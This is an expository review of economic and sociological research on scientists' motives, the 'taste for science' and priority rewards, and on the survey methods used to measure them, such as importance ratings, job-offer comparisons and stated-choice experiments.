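# What surveys show about scientists' motives and their taste for science

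## The idea that scientists have a taste for science

A taste for science is a preference for the features of academic research: publication, recognition by peers, freedom to choose one's projects, and basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Economists use "taste" to mean a lasting preference that a person will give something up to satisfy. The idea grew out of two literatures. From the 1950s sociologists described how hard scientists compete for credit, and economists later asked what kind of people scientists must be for this competition to produce any research. The economist Scott Stern drew the two together in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), arguing that the system works only if scientists have a taste for science.

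### Credit for being first

According to *The reward system of science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton took the goal of science to be extending certified knowledge, roughly knowledge that other people have checked, and derived four norms from it. Universalism means judging a claim on its merits, whoever makes it. Communism means that findings belong to everybody. Disinterestedness means not bending results for private gain, and organized scepticism means that the community tests a claim before accepting it.

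Under Merton's norm of communism, scientists give their findings away and so cannot sell them. Merton argued in 1957 that the only property right they keep is other people's recognition that they produced the result. That recognition goes to whoever finds the result first, which is what sociologists mean by priority. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses Merton's passage as its epigraph.

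Many scientists have behaved as if being recognised as first were worth a great deal. Newton fought Leibniz over the calculus. Stein's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, list famous disputes alongside Merton's count of 264 cases in which several researchers made the same discovery independently. *Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in Science* (Stephan and Levin, 1996) adds the race for superconductivity, in which scientists at the research company Bellcore reportedly had somebody drive their manuscript to the journal because the overnight post was too slow. These stories show that some scientists badly want to be first. They are little help in judging how many do, or whether those scientists want the honour itself or the career that comes with it.

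### The economists' version

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David restated Merton's account in economic terms. Knowledge is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and its author can hardly stop people from using it once it is published. Markets pay too little for such goods. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they distinguished two communities by their attitude to this problem. Scientists, in their role as scientists, care about the stock of knowledge as something for everyone to use, while technologists care about the income that private parties can draw from a discovery.

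Dasgupta and David (1994) gave the fuller statement in *Toward a new economics of science*. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki of notes on academic papers, their argument starts from the fact that research is very hard for outsiders to monitor. A funder who sees no result after three years cannot easily tell a lazy researcher from an unlucky one. Society can respond by doing the research through government, by granting monopolies such as patents, or by subsidising researchers without giving them exclusive rights to their findings. Subsidised researchers then need another reward for success, and priority, the credit for being first, provides it. The funder doesn't have to monitor their work, because the community can see who published first.

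Priority also leads researchers to publish quickly, because nobody can claim credit for a secret. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the rule of priority as an incentive scheme for disclosure. In a passage quoted by Stephan and Levin, the physicist John Ziman contrasts the alchemist, who hoarded his secret to make gold, with the scientist, who publishes a finding for "a million pennies of recognition" from those who use it.

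The weakness of rewarding only the first team to make a discovery is that a researcher can do years of competent work and end with nothing. According to Stephan and Levin, universities therefore pay scientists a guaranteed salary plus raises and promotions that depend on publications and citations. The salary keeps scientists in the profession when other teams beat them to a discovery, and the raises and promotions give them a reason to compete.

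Stern, who credits the point to Merton, says that the priority system depends on how much scientists care about its peculiar rewards: credit from later researchers, a reputation among colleagues, a post at a prestigious institution, and resources for more research. Stern adds that a wish for credit leads to a taste for a whole way of working, because scientists who value credit will also value what helps them secure it, namely publishing, setting their own research priorities and staying with a topic for years.

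It is tempting to conclude that since science does work, scientists must have the taste. A bare formula (a simplification, with no claim to realism) shows why that does not follow. Write the payoff from entering a race as

*w* + *p* × (*v* × *C* + *M*)

where *w* is the guaranteed salary, *p* the chance of being first, *C* the credit for being first, *v* the weight that this scientist puts on credit, and *M* the extra money that credit later brings. A scientist with no taste for credit at all (*v* = 0) will still race if *M* is large enough. Anyone watching the race sees only the effect of the whole bracket.

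Stern replies that *M* is usually small, because scientists' incomes rise slowly over a career and many of the great honours, such as a Nobel Prize, come extremely late. This is reasonable for the average academic but less convincing for the life sciences, where Stephan and Levin argued that university researchers had begun trading reputation for patents and company stakes, and that some had become rich by doing so.

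The theory usually assumes that the winner of a scientific race takes all the credit. Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, where a question tends to have one right answer. Journals in the field require authors to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, and the archive keeps the data hidden, usually for two to six months. Two teams that upload the same protein before either structure becomes public have therefore finished the same project without seeing each other's data. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, so it still got 44 percent of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal.

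Being first was also only part of what brought citations. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65 percent of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent, less than the lab it had beaten.

When Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine losing such a race, the biologists expected a much harsher penalty, predicting on average 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They also estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, compared with about 3 percent in the data. If scientists act on these beliefs, the reward for priority motivates them more than the citation counts would suggest. Evidence from one field cannot establish this for all of science, though Hill and Stein suspect that their broad conclusions also apply to neighbouring life sciences.

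### Puzzle, recognition and money

Credit is only one thing a scientist might want. Stephan and Levin name three motives: love of the puzzle, reputation, and the money that comes with success. In her lecture slides, Stephan calls them puzzle, ribbon and gold.

The puzzle, as a motive, is the pleasure of finding something out. Stephan and Levin quote the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who described research as a kind of game in which "the solution of the puzzle is its own reward". They add that most writers on the subject think this pleasure is not enough to keep people doing research, which is why Merton and his successors put so much weight on recognition. As for money, they retell a story from Henry Rosovsky, a former Harvard dean, who asked one of the university's most eminent scientists where his inspiration came from and was told, without hesitation, "Money and flattery."

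The scheme is a good list of rewards, but it is hard to use for sorting people by motive because the same work can earn all of them. A biologist who works out the shape of a protein enjoys the solution, gets a paper and some citations, and may get a raise because of those citations. Reputation also brings grants, which pay for work on more puzzles. Stephan and Levin offer low pay as one sign that scientists love the puzzle, since their salaries look small for people with so much training. But low pay is equally consistent with a love of recognition, or with young people overrating their chances of fame.

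Even the wish for freedom, a central part of the taste for science, can have more than one motive. A scientist may want to choose her own projects because she is curious, or because pursuing her own long-running agenda is the surest way to build a reputation. Most likely it is some of both. Charles Darwin, quoted by Stein, said that his love of natural science had been "much aided by the ambition to be esteemed by my fellow naturalists".

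The mixture of motives can change over a lifetime too. Stephan thinks an interest in puzzles first drew many scientists to the field, while the taste for recognition, according to the sociologists, grows during training and afterwards. The same person might therefore honestly answer the same survey question differently as a student and as a professor.

### Motives, incentives and the word "intrinsic"

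Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, a study of scientists and engineers in American firms, distinguish incentives from motives. An incentive is a benefit that depends on a person's effort or performance, such as a bonus that a firm pays for each patent application. A motive is the person's preference for that kind of benefit, such as how much an engineer cares about money. In the formula above, *C* is an incentive and *v* is a motive. Priority is thus an incentive, and the taste for science is a bundle of motives. In these terms, Stern's point is that the incentive does little for people who lack the motive.

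Incentives can change how scientists work even when their motives are the same. A scientist who moves to a laboratory that pays for publications and then publishes more may have wanted to publish all along, or may just be responding to the new bonus. Stein's slides report that the most promising protein structures attract the most competition, and that teams finish them faster and do them less well. This could happen even if the hurried teams had the same motives as other teams.

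Sauermann and Cohen also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motives. An intrinsic motive is a desire for a benefit that comes from the work itself or from within the person, such as the challenge of a hard problem. An extrinsic motive is a desire for something that others give after judging the work, such as a salary.

Peer recognition is extrinsic by this distinction, even though it isn't money, because peers have to grant it. Stern, however, calls the wish for recognition intrinsic, meaning that scientists value it for its own sake and would want it even if it paid nothing. The stricter definitions are more useful for comparing surveys. Under them, the taste for science combines an intrinsic motive, the wish for freedom, with an extrinsic one, the wish for recognition.

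A wish to contribute to society is harder to classify, and Sauermann and Cohen say it may have both intrinsic and extrinsic aspects. Curing a patient seems extrinsic because the cure is separate from the pleasure of doing the research. But the scientist's satisfaction in the cure seems intrinsic, because it is her own and not a reward from an employer or committee. If she also enjoys being thanked, that part is extrinsic.

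Among 1,707 people with doctorates who rated the importance of several job features in a national survey, those who cared more about contributing to society also tended to care somewhat more about intellectual challenge and independence (correlations of about 0.32 for each). The correlation with caring about salary was practically zero. Some people may rate everything as very important, but that would also have raised the correlation with salary, so it probably doesn't explain much of the link with challenge. However, the wish to contribute was just as strongly correlated with a wish for responsibility, so it is not simply a form of intellectual curiosity.

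A narrower version of this wish is mission motivation, the desire to bring about one particular result, such as curing a given disease. Unlike the taste for science, this desire can in principle be satisfied no matter who publishes first, so a scientist with no other motive should be glad when a rival succeeds sooner.

### Five claims in a chain

People who invoke the taste for science often slide from the modest statement that scientists like their freedom to the much bolder one that their tastes steer research. Between the two lies a chain of claims, each of which needs evidence of its own:

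1. Scientists differ in how strong a taste for science they have.
2. The taste sorts them into jobs, for instance into universities or companies.
3. They pay for it by accepting lower wages.
4. It changes how they work: how long, how hard, how inventively.
5. It changes what they work on.

The early claims can be true without the later ones. If all scientists had the same taste for science, employers who offered freedom could still pay less, as Stern estimated they do from young biologists' competing job offers, but taste would not sort scientists between employers. Even if taste does sort them, and the keenest go to universities, they might study the same things there as they would have in a company. Sorting also makes the claims about work harder to test. If people who love publishing choose employers who reward it, a survey that compares them with everyone else mixes the effect of the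 rewards with the effect of loving publishing. Sauermann and Cohen raise this worry about their own results.

The claim that motives affect what scientists work on, and not only how they work, has the weakest support. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives could affect results partly through project choice, since a scientist who wants a challenge may pick harder projects and one who fears failure may pick safer ones. They had no measure of project choice and did not test this idea. It also assumes that scientists have some say over their assignments. In firms they often do, because managers cannot easily judge how to attack a technical problem, but how much say they have surely varies by employer.

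The parts of the taste for science may also lead scientists to choose different problems, though this is more an inference from the theory than a finding. Stephan and Levin report arguments that races for priority draw more entrants than society would want, and that scientists facing uncertain discoveries end up with similar portfolios of projects. A strong wish for credit could therefore lead people towards crowded problems, where recognition is most visible, while curiosity could lead them almost anywhere. A survey that combined the two into a single score might find no link with problem choice even if each had a strong effect.

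Whether researchers' stated motives affect their choice of problems also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, because many alignment researchers say that a mission drives them. If that mission affects which problems they choose, then whom the field recruits partly determines what it studies. If it doesn't, the choice depends on credit, funding and employers, however sincere the recruits are.

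## How surveys measure what scientists want

All five claims about the taste for science depend on distinguishing a strong taste from a weak one. Researchers have tried four methods. They ask scientists to rate the importance of job features, compare the real job offers that one person received, have people choose between hypothetical jobs, or ask directly how much pay someone would give up. These methods produce different kinds of numbers, and each can mislead in a different way.

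### Importance ratings

The cheapest method is to ask people to rate a list of job features. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, does this in its Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which covers people with American doctorates in science, engineering or health. In 2001 the NSF asked them to think about a job and say "how important is each of the following factors to you", from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). It repeated the question in 2003. About 80 percent of those it approached replied each time, a high rate for a survey.

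Sauermann and Cohen studied 1,707 company researchers, all of whom answered both times. In the table of the researchers' ratings, the standard deviation shows how far individual answers typically were from the average.

| Job feature | Average (1 to 4) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | 0.47 |
| Independence | 3.56 | 0.57 |
| Salary | 3.49 | 0.53 |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | 0.65 |
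| Job security | 3.40 | 0.61 |
| Level of responsibility | 3.35 | 0.63 |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 | 0.68 |

The highest and lowest averages are only half a point apart, and nearly everything is rated "important". Intellectual challenge averages 3.75 on a scale with a maximum of 4, so at least three quarters of the sample gave it the top rating. About half did so for salary. The top rating for challenge therefore doesn't distinguish engineers who would resign over a dull project from those who would just prefer not to be bored.

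The order of the averages is not much more helpful. Respondents rated challenge above salary on average, but they didn't have to give up any salary to do so. They also had jobs, earning about $92,000 a year on average, and some may have been thinking about how much the next raise mattered to them rather than how much they would mind losing a third of their pay.

Sauermann and Cohen regret that the list also had no item for the wish to solve practical problems or see one's team succeed, or for peer recognition, which Merton thought held the whole system together. Independence, their measure of autonomy, covers only one part of the taste for science.

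Even so, people who gave higher ratings to challenge, independence and salary also applied for more patents, so the scores are not pure noise. The ratings could still be distorted, and Sauermann and Cohen discuss several ways this could happen.

Survey answers can be distorted by social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. A scientist may feel that she ought to care about hard problems and not about money. Sauermann and Cohen accept that this could have shifted the averages. They think it less likely to have created the link with patents, because the NSF, unlike some surveys of inventors, did not ask people to explain their own success. Someone who has just been asked why she patents has a reason to offer a noble motive. They add that contributing to society sounds as admirable as enjoying a challenge, yet only enjoying a challenge was associated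 with more patents. This is a decent defence of the correlations but not of the averages, which the bias affects most, so the 3.75 average for challenge does not prove that scientists love a challenge.

Another problem is common-method bias, a false link between two answers that arises because the same person gave both in the same way. Some people tick high numbers all the way down a page. If a researcher then correlates "I value challenge" with "I am creative", both on a scale of 1 to 4, that habit alone will produce a positive correlation. Sauermann and Cohen answer that they measured output by a count of patent applications, not a rating, and that most correlations between the seven motives were below 0.30 or statistically insignificant. However, the respondents also reported the patents themselves, so a person who exaggerates his love of challenge might also exaggerate his patent count.

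Sauermann and Cohen also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. It found one group, made up of challenge, independence, responsibility and advancement. This could reflect a general appetite for demanding work, or partly a habit of ticking high numbers. They did not merge the four into a single score, because the items were not written to measure one thing and were related to patents in different ways. They did average challenge and independence, which had a correlation of about 0.46. That is high for this survey, but many people still rated one above the other.

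### How stable the ratings are

The same people answered in 2001 and 2003, so Sauermann and Cohen could check whether people's motives lasted. Challenge got the same score both times from 77 percent of them, and independence from 66 percent. The average of the challenge and independence scores moved by half a point or less for 90 percent, and half a point is the change when someone moves one of the two answers by one step.

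These figures overstate how consistent people's answers are, because so many people chose the top rating. The average and standard deviation for challenge fit a sample in which a little over three quarters ticked 4 and nearly everyone else ticked 3. If everyone had drawn a second answer at random from that same mix, about 64 percent would still have matched their first. The same rough calculation gives 49 percent for independence. Actual agreement was 13 points higher than chance for challenge and 17 points higher for independence, so the answers do persist, but much of the agreement comes from answers clustering at the top of the scale.

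Stability is also not accuracy. Someone who wants to seem curious in 2001 will probably want to seem curious in 2003.

A harder problem is that people may adjust their stated motives to the rewards they got. A chemist whose inventions never earned him anything may conclude that money doesn't matter much to him, and one whose difficult project worked may decide that he likes difficult work. The motive would then be a result of the career, not a cause. To test for this, Sauermann and Cohen looked at whether people with more patents, or a growing number of them, changed their ratings of challenge or salary between the two surveys. They found no relationship.

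The test is useful but covers only two years, and the respondents had held their doctorates for nearly twelve years on average. If people adjust their motives to their rewards early in their careers, a survey at this stage would miss the change. Sauermann and Cohen also found that motives differed somewhat between firms, although the firm explained only a small share of the variation. Firms may hire like-minded people, or people may come to want what their colleagues want, and ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

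### Two chemists with the same ratings

Trade-off questions can reveal differences that ratings miss. In an invented example, two chemists, Vera and Tom, both rate challenge 4, independence 4 and salary 3. Each has an offer of $120,000 from a company that assigns its chemists their projects. A researcher asks each for the lowest salary at which they would instead join an otherwise identical company where chemists choose their own projects. Vera says $90,000 and Tom says $114,000.

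Vera would thus give up $30,000 a year for autonomy, a quarter of her salary, and Tom $6,000, a twentieth of his. If the second company offers $100,000, it will hire Vera but not Tom. Their ratings could not have predicted this, because "very important" covers everything above some threshold, and because they rated independence and salary separately and never had to choose between them.

Let *F* be how much a scientist values the freedom and *m* how much she values a dollar. She will accept any pay cut smaller than

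*F* / *m*

The formula also shows that the pay cut Vera would accept is a good guide to which job she will take but a poorer guide to her reasons. Her price may be higher because she cares more about choosing her projects (a larger *F*), or because her husband earns well and she can spare the money (a smaller *m*).

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about working in companies that restrict publishing. Some wanted to publish to help their careers, some to advance science, and some to win funding for later work. These reasons predicted how much extra pay they required to give up publishing, even after Sauermann and Roach controlled for how important each person said publishing was. This may be because money replaces some of these benefits better than others. A scientist who publishes to earn more later can accept the money now, but one who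 believes that findings should be open has less reason to.

An importance scale also cannot record dislike. Sauermann and Roach found that some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The lowest score on a scale like the NSF's is "not important at all", so a person who would pay to avoid writing papers looks the same as one who is indifferent to them. The price a scientist puts on publishing can show this dislike because it can be negative.

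### Comparing real job offers

Vera and Tom answered a hypothetical question. In a real job offer, the employer has committed to a salary. The multiple-offer method, which Stern introduced in his study of young biologists, estimates the price of a job feature by comparing several offers made to the same person.

The need for several offers comes from differences in ability. The best scientists tend to get offers with more freedom and more money. A researcher who compared one scientist's job with another's could easily find that freedom goes with higher pay, and might conclude that scientists pay nothing for it. Stern therefore asked biologists who were looking for jobs to describe each offer they had: the salary, any bonus or stock options, whether the employer allowed and rewarded publishing, and whether they could continue their own research. The calculation is then

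salary offered = *a* + *θ* × *S* + error

where *a* is a constant for each person, *S* is 1 if the employer is oriented towards science and 0 if not, and *θ* is the number that comes out. The constant is an individual fixed effect, a statistical control that compares each person only with himself or herself. If an invented biologist has an offer of $70,000 from a firm that lets her publish and $78,000 from one that doesn't, her two offers point to a *θ* of minus $8,000. Her talent is the same in both and drops out. A negative *θ* is a compensating differential, the part of a wage difference that pays for a pleasant or unpleasant feature of the job.

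However, *θ* is a market price, so it reflects the firm's interests as well as the scientist's taste. A firm may profit from letting its scientists publish, because they hear about new discoveries sooner, and it may share some of that profit with them. Suppose a biologist would give up $15,000 to publish, and the firm passes on $6,000 of its gain. The job that allows publishing will then pay only $9,000 less than the one that doesn't. If the firm passed on more than $15,000, the job that allows publishing would pay more, and it would look as if scientists had to be paid extra to publish.

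A single market price is also a poor measure of how much scientists differ in their taste for science. Sauermann and Roach argue that a firm might keep its results secret without paying much extra if it attracts the scientists who care little about publishing. The gap between offers would then be small even if half the profession would never work there at any normal salary.

Stern collected data from 107 biologists, but excluding non-research jobs and people with only one offer left 66 biologists with 166 offers between them. He noted that people with more offers are probably more attractive candidates. More than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, so a comparison based on permission alone depends on the few that did not. Controlling for ability also does not remove other differences between employers, such as a better location, if those differences are correlated with a scientific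 orientation.

### Choosing between invented jobs

Real job offers are hard to collect on a large scale, partly because they are confidential and partly because a professorship in France and one in Texas differ in everything from pensions to health insurance. For these reasons, Janger and Nowotny (2013) used invented jobs in *Career choices in academia*. In their stated-choice experiment, more than 10,000 researchers chose between jobs whose features varied at random.

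Each researcher saw three academic jobs and picked the most attractive, ignoring their current job and assuming that the three were alike in every respect not mentioned. Of the twelve features described, four concerned pay and benefits: net salary, the patient's share of health costs, the pension, and one perk, such as childcare or a job offer for a partner. Another was the quality of life in the country, rated as worse than, the same as or better than at home. The other seven were working conditions. Salaries ranged from $25,000 to $65,000 for researchers early in their careers and from $45,000 to $85,000 for established ones.

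Researchers estimate how much each feature of a job changes the chance that people will choose it, then compare that effect with the effect of salary to express it in dollars. If an early promise of independence raises the chance as much as an extra $10,000 in salary does, the average respondent values the promise at about $10,000.

Random variation lets the experiment separate the appeal of good colleagues from the appeal of a high salary. In real life, the universities with the best colleagues often pay well too, so it is hard to tell which attracted a candidate. In the experiment, good colleagues come with a low salary as often as with a high one.

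The drawback is that the survey can only measure preferences for the features its designer lists. Janger and Nowotny limited their list because a complete one would be too long to weigh up. Even with twelve features, choosing among three jobs means comparing 36 items, and tired respondents may look only at the salary and one or two others. Respondents may also make assumptions about features that aren't listed, such as that a badly paid job is at an obscure university, despite the instruction to treat everything else as equal. Since they had to pick the best of three jobs, their choices don't show whether they would have been tempted to move for any of them.

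Janger and Nowotny also report that, by mistake, the survey failed to tell respondents which currency the salaries were in. Respondents could still choose sensibly between the three jobs, because the larger number is better whatever the currency. But the value of the gap between 45,000 and 55,000 depends on whether a respondent was thinking of dollars, euros or pounds, so the mistake matters most when an analyst wants to estimate how much money other job features are worth.

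### Asking for a price

The most direct method is to ask scientists how much they would need to be paid to take different jobs. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked for reservation wages, the lowest salaries at which a person would accept a job, at firms that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. The difference between a person's reservation wages at two such firms shows how much salary that person would give up to publish more freely.

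Unlike the comparison of offers, this method produces a whole distribution, including the people at either end. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found some doctoral candidates who would hardly give up publishing at any price and others who would give it up for no extra pay, including over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs. That share deserves some caution, because a respondent in a hurry can also produce a price of zero by typing the same salary twice.

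Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors to imagine four changes to their present jobs over the next five years: an extra $250,000 of guaranteed research funding, an extra $1 million, no administrative duties, or 20 more hours of administrative duties a month. For each change, professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it. In pilot tests, people had found this easier than naming the salary at which they would be indifferent. The median professor would accept a salary cut of $5,000 a year for the extra $250,000. Over five years that is $25,000, or 10 cents for each dollar of funding.

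Nobody lost any salary by answering, so people may name a large sacrifice because they don't have to make it, or a small one because they treat the question as the start of a negotiation. Bertolotti and colleagues tested for one version of this problem by also asking the professors how much they would pay each month for fast internet at home, which should have nothing to do with how productive they are as researchers. Economists call this a benchmark good. If those who would pay a lot for the internet would also pay a lot for research funding, some of them are probably just naming big numbers. In most comparisons the two answers were unrelated, and where they were related the link was small. The professors' answers also made economic sense, since those with higher hourly earnings would pay more to be rid of administration.

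This check is reassuring about careless answers, but less so about sincere answers that would change if the contract were real. If every professor overstated by half the sacrifice they would make for funding, but did not overstate the one they would make for the internet, the check would miss it.

Answers can also depend on whether a question asks about gaining something or losing it. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who takes publishing for granted may ask for a large premium to lose it but accept only a much smaller pay cut to gain it. Bertolotti and colleagues asked about both more and fewer duties but treated the answers as symmetric in their model. They asked only about gaining research funding, not losing it.

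Bertolotti and colleagues emailed 131,672 professors, and 3.33 percent completed the survey, leaving 4,003 usable responses. To test whether the few who replied were unusual, the team had offered randomly chosen professors a lottery ticket, a say in a charity donation, both or neither, and had sent some of them reminders. These inducements raised the response rate but shouldn't change how much anyone values research money, so comparing the groups can show whether people who are harder to persuade answer differently. The team found no sign that they do. Those who replied also had publication and grant records much like those of professors who didn't. Neither check can show how professors who would have ignored every inducement value research money.

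### Stated preferences and what people do

The best way to check a stated preference is to see what the person does afterwards, which for jobs would mean following respondents until they accept one. A survey about academic journals shows the value and limits of a smaller version of this check. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 tenure-track professors in the United States to name the outlet where they would most like to publish. The professors then listed the outlets they would consider and chose between pairs of them, with an average of 46 pairs each.

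Only 3.3 percent of the choices contradicted the ranking that the researchers inferred from the rest. But the outlet that a professor had named at the start was often not the one that ranked first in their choices. On a scale from 0 for the outlet that the professor's field ranks lowest to 1 for the highest, the outlets people named averaged 0.72, and those they favoured in the pairs averaged 0.81. Both answers were hypothetical, so neither is clearly the true preference, but the gap shows that the same person can answer a direct question and a series of choices differently in the same survey.

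Van Buskirk and colleagues then compared the choices with the professors' publication records. On average, professors had published in about one more of their own five favourite outlets than of the field's five favourites. Their preferences may have influenced where they published, but a professor may also have lowered her sights to journals that accept her work, or learned to value a journal by publishing in it.

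Professors at different career stages had similar preferences, so Van Buskirk and colleagues infer that people form them before becoming faculty. This counts against the idea that professors slowly adjust their wishes to their success. The similarity doesn't show what happens earlier, during doctoral training, when people are still learning which journals and jobs they can hope for.

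## What doctoral students and researchers say they want, and the careers they choose

Universities offer scientists more freedom and more opportunity to publish than companies do. If taste sorts scientists into jobs, those who care most about freedom and publishing should tend to work in universities, and by their own account they do. This could be due to selection, where people with a strong taste for science choose jobs that satisfy it, or to socialisation, where a job or the training for it changes what people want. A chemist at a drug company who says that publishing doesn't matter much to her may have joined because she never cared about papers, or she may have stopped caring after ten years among colleagues who rarely write any.

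An employer who wants staff with a strong taste for science has to recruit them if selection explains the pattern, but could perhaps develop that taste in its staff if socialisation does. A single survey of people already in their jobs can't show which, because both explanations predict the same answers. Researchers can better tell the two apart if they know what people wanted before they took the job, survey the same people more than once, or find cases where chance gave some people more contact with research than others.

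### Students who lean towards industry

In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. They measured taste for science by students' desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and by their interest in basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia. They also cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in downstream work, which is closer to a finished product.

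These students were still in training, so a company is unlikely to have taught them to care less about papers. That favours selection over socialisation by employers as an explanation. But universities had been training them and may already have shaped their tastes. The students also reported their tastes and their preferred careers in the same survey, so those who had settled on industry may have played down publishing, if only to feel at ease with their choice.

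Students who prefer industry don't necessarily care less about research itself. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) reports that the students associated industrial research with better access to resources and cutting-edge equipment. A biologist who loves puzzles and wants the best microscope might therefore choose a company. The students also believed that the two sectors differed dramatically in independence, salaries and opportunities to publish. If they exaggerated these differences, some were basing their choice on stereotypes.

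### Scientists already in universities and companies

Sauermann and Stephan could check those stereotypes because the National Science Foundation had asked scientists in both sectors the same questions in 2003. They studied 5,018 people with doctorates in the life or physical sciences who spent much of their time on research, 1,831 at companies and 3,187 at universities, colleges or medical schools. They left out postdoctoral researchers, whose jobs are temporary and can lead to either sector.

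The last column of the table, calculated from their percentages, shows how often somebody would correctly guess a scientist's sector from that one fact if half the scientists worked in each sector. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

| | Companies | Universities | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly does basic research | 6% | 70% | 82% |
| Applied for a patent in the past five years | 50% | 16% | 67% |
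| Published a paper in the past five years | 62% | 92% | 65% |
| Very satisfied with independence | 51% | 78% | 64% |
| Rates independence "very important" | 61% | 81% | 60% |
| Rates salary "very important" | 47% | 37% | 55% |

Academic and industrial scientists differ much more in the work they do than in what they say they want. Knowing that a scientist does basic research makes it almost certain where she works, but knowing that she values independence predicts it only a little better than a coin toss. In 100 random pairs of one academic and one industrial scientist, on average both or neither would call independence very important in 57 pairs, only the academic would in 32, and only the industrial scientist would in 11.

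The ratings may overstate even this gap. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that academics may feel more obliged to say they value independence, and that industrial scientists may feel freer to admit an interest in money. But importance ratings are also coarse, so they could understate the gap.

Companies also look less restrictive in the table than they did to the students, since just over half of industrial scientists were very satisfied with their independence. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of freedom, because people who want little freedom are easily satisfied, but the gap between the sectors remained after Sauermann and Stephan controlled for how much each person valued independence.

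Academics might value independence more than industrial scientists do because they do more basic research, which might attract people who like to be left alone. Sauermann and Stephan tested this by controlling for the type of research, and the gap between the two groups hardly shrank. Within each sector, working scientists who did basic research did not value independence significantly more than otherwise similar scientists who did applied research. This fits poorly with the idea of a taste for science, which is supposed to include both a wish for freedom and a liking for basic research.

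Publishing is also a poor guide to scientists' taste for science, because it depends so much on the kind of work they do. Sauermann and Stephan predicted what an imaginary biomedical scientist would do in each sector if he did applied research, had earned his doctorate ten years ago from an average programme and supervised two people. He would have an 88 percent chance of having published in the past five years if he worked for a company and a 94 percent chance if he worked for a university, a difference that is not statistically significant. His chance of having applied for a patent would be 48 percent at the company and 12 percent at the university. A company scientist who publishes little may therefore be developing products, which yields fewer papers, and one who patents a lot may be following company policy.

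Sauermann and Stephan expected both selection and socialisation to produce the gap in preferences, but they say their data cannot separate the two. Since the 1960s, researchers have described "accommodation", in which industrial scientists gradually become less academic and more commercial. If this effect were strong, industrial scientists who had been out of graduate school longer should care less about independence and more about salary. Instead, they valued independence about as much as recent graduates did, and salary slightly less. This is weak evidence against accommodation, because those who disliked corporate life may have left, and older generations may have started out with different tastes.

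Academics who were not on the tenure track (the path to a permanent professorship) were less likely to call independence very important and less satisfied with the independence they had. Perhaps scientists who don't mind working on other people's projects take such jobs, or perhaps people who can't have independence persuade themselves that they don't much want it.

Employers' choices also affect which careers graduates enter. *Perceived career prospects and their influence on the sector of employment*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis on recent doctoral graduates in the Netherlands, concludes that academia selects against certain graduates, including those with a taste for societal impact. If so, a survey of professors would understate how many trained scientists want their research to be useful.

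### Interest in academia as the PhD goes on

Students near the end of a doctorate want an academic career less than beginners do. Sauermann and Stephan (2013) point out in *Conflicting Logics?* that scholars often assume either that people enter scientific training with a strong taste for science or that graduate school instils it. On either assumption, students near the end should want an academic career at least as much as beginners.

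Sauermann and Roach (2012), in *Science PhD Career Preferences*, surveyed 4,109 students of the life sciences, chemistry and physics at 39 leading American universities in 2010. They asked students to put job availability aside and rate how attractive they found each of several careers. They then compared students who had not yet passed their qualifying exams with students who were looking for a job or would be within a year. A professorship focused on research was the top choice, or tied for it, among the following shares:

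| Field | Early in the PhD | Late in the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 57% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 45% | 32% |
| Physics | 60% | 53% |

Late students were also more likely than early ones to find such a career unattractive. Among chemists, the share was 38 percent of late students and 22 percent of early ones.

But the early and late students were different people. The late ones had entered graduate school some years earlier, perhaps when the job market was different, and may have been less keen on academia from the start. So Sauermann and Roach also asked the late students to recall how certain they had been, when they started the PhD, that they wanted to pursue each career. Among life scientists, 18.3 percent had rated a research professorship highest at the start and no longer did, while 8.7 percent had moved the other way, a net fall of 9.6 percentage points. The net fall was 12.8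 points in physics and 5 in chemistry.

Both methods show a decline, but its size differs between them. Chemistry has the largest fall when early students are compared with late ones, and the smallest when late students recall their earlier views. Sauermann and Roach argue that people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones, which would make the recalled change too small. That could explain the difference in chemistry but not in physics, where the recalled fall was the larger one. The wording may also matter, since students rated how certain they had been of pursuing a career, but how attractive they find it now. Among life scientists, government research jobs gained 10.9 points when late students looked back, although late students did not find these jobs significantly more attractive than early students did. Perhaps few people begin a PhD certain that they will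 work for the government, but many would rate such work as attractive.

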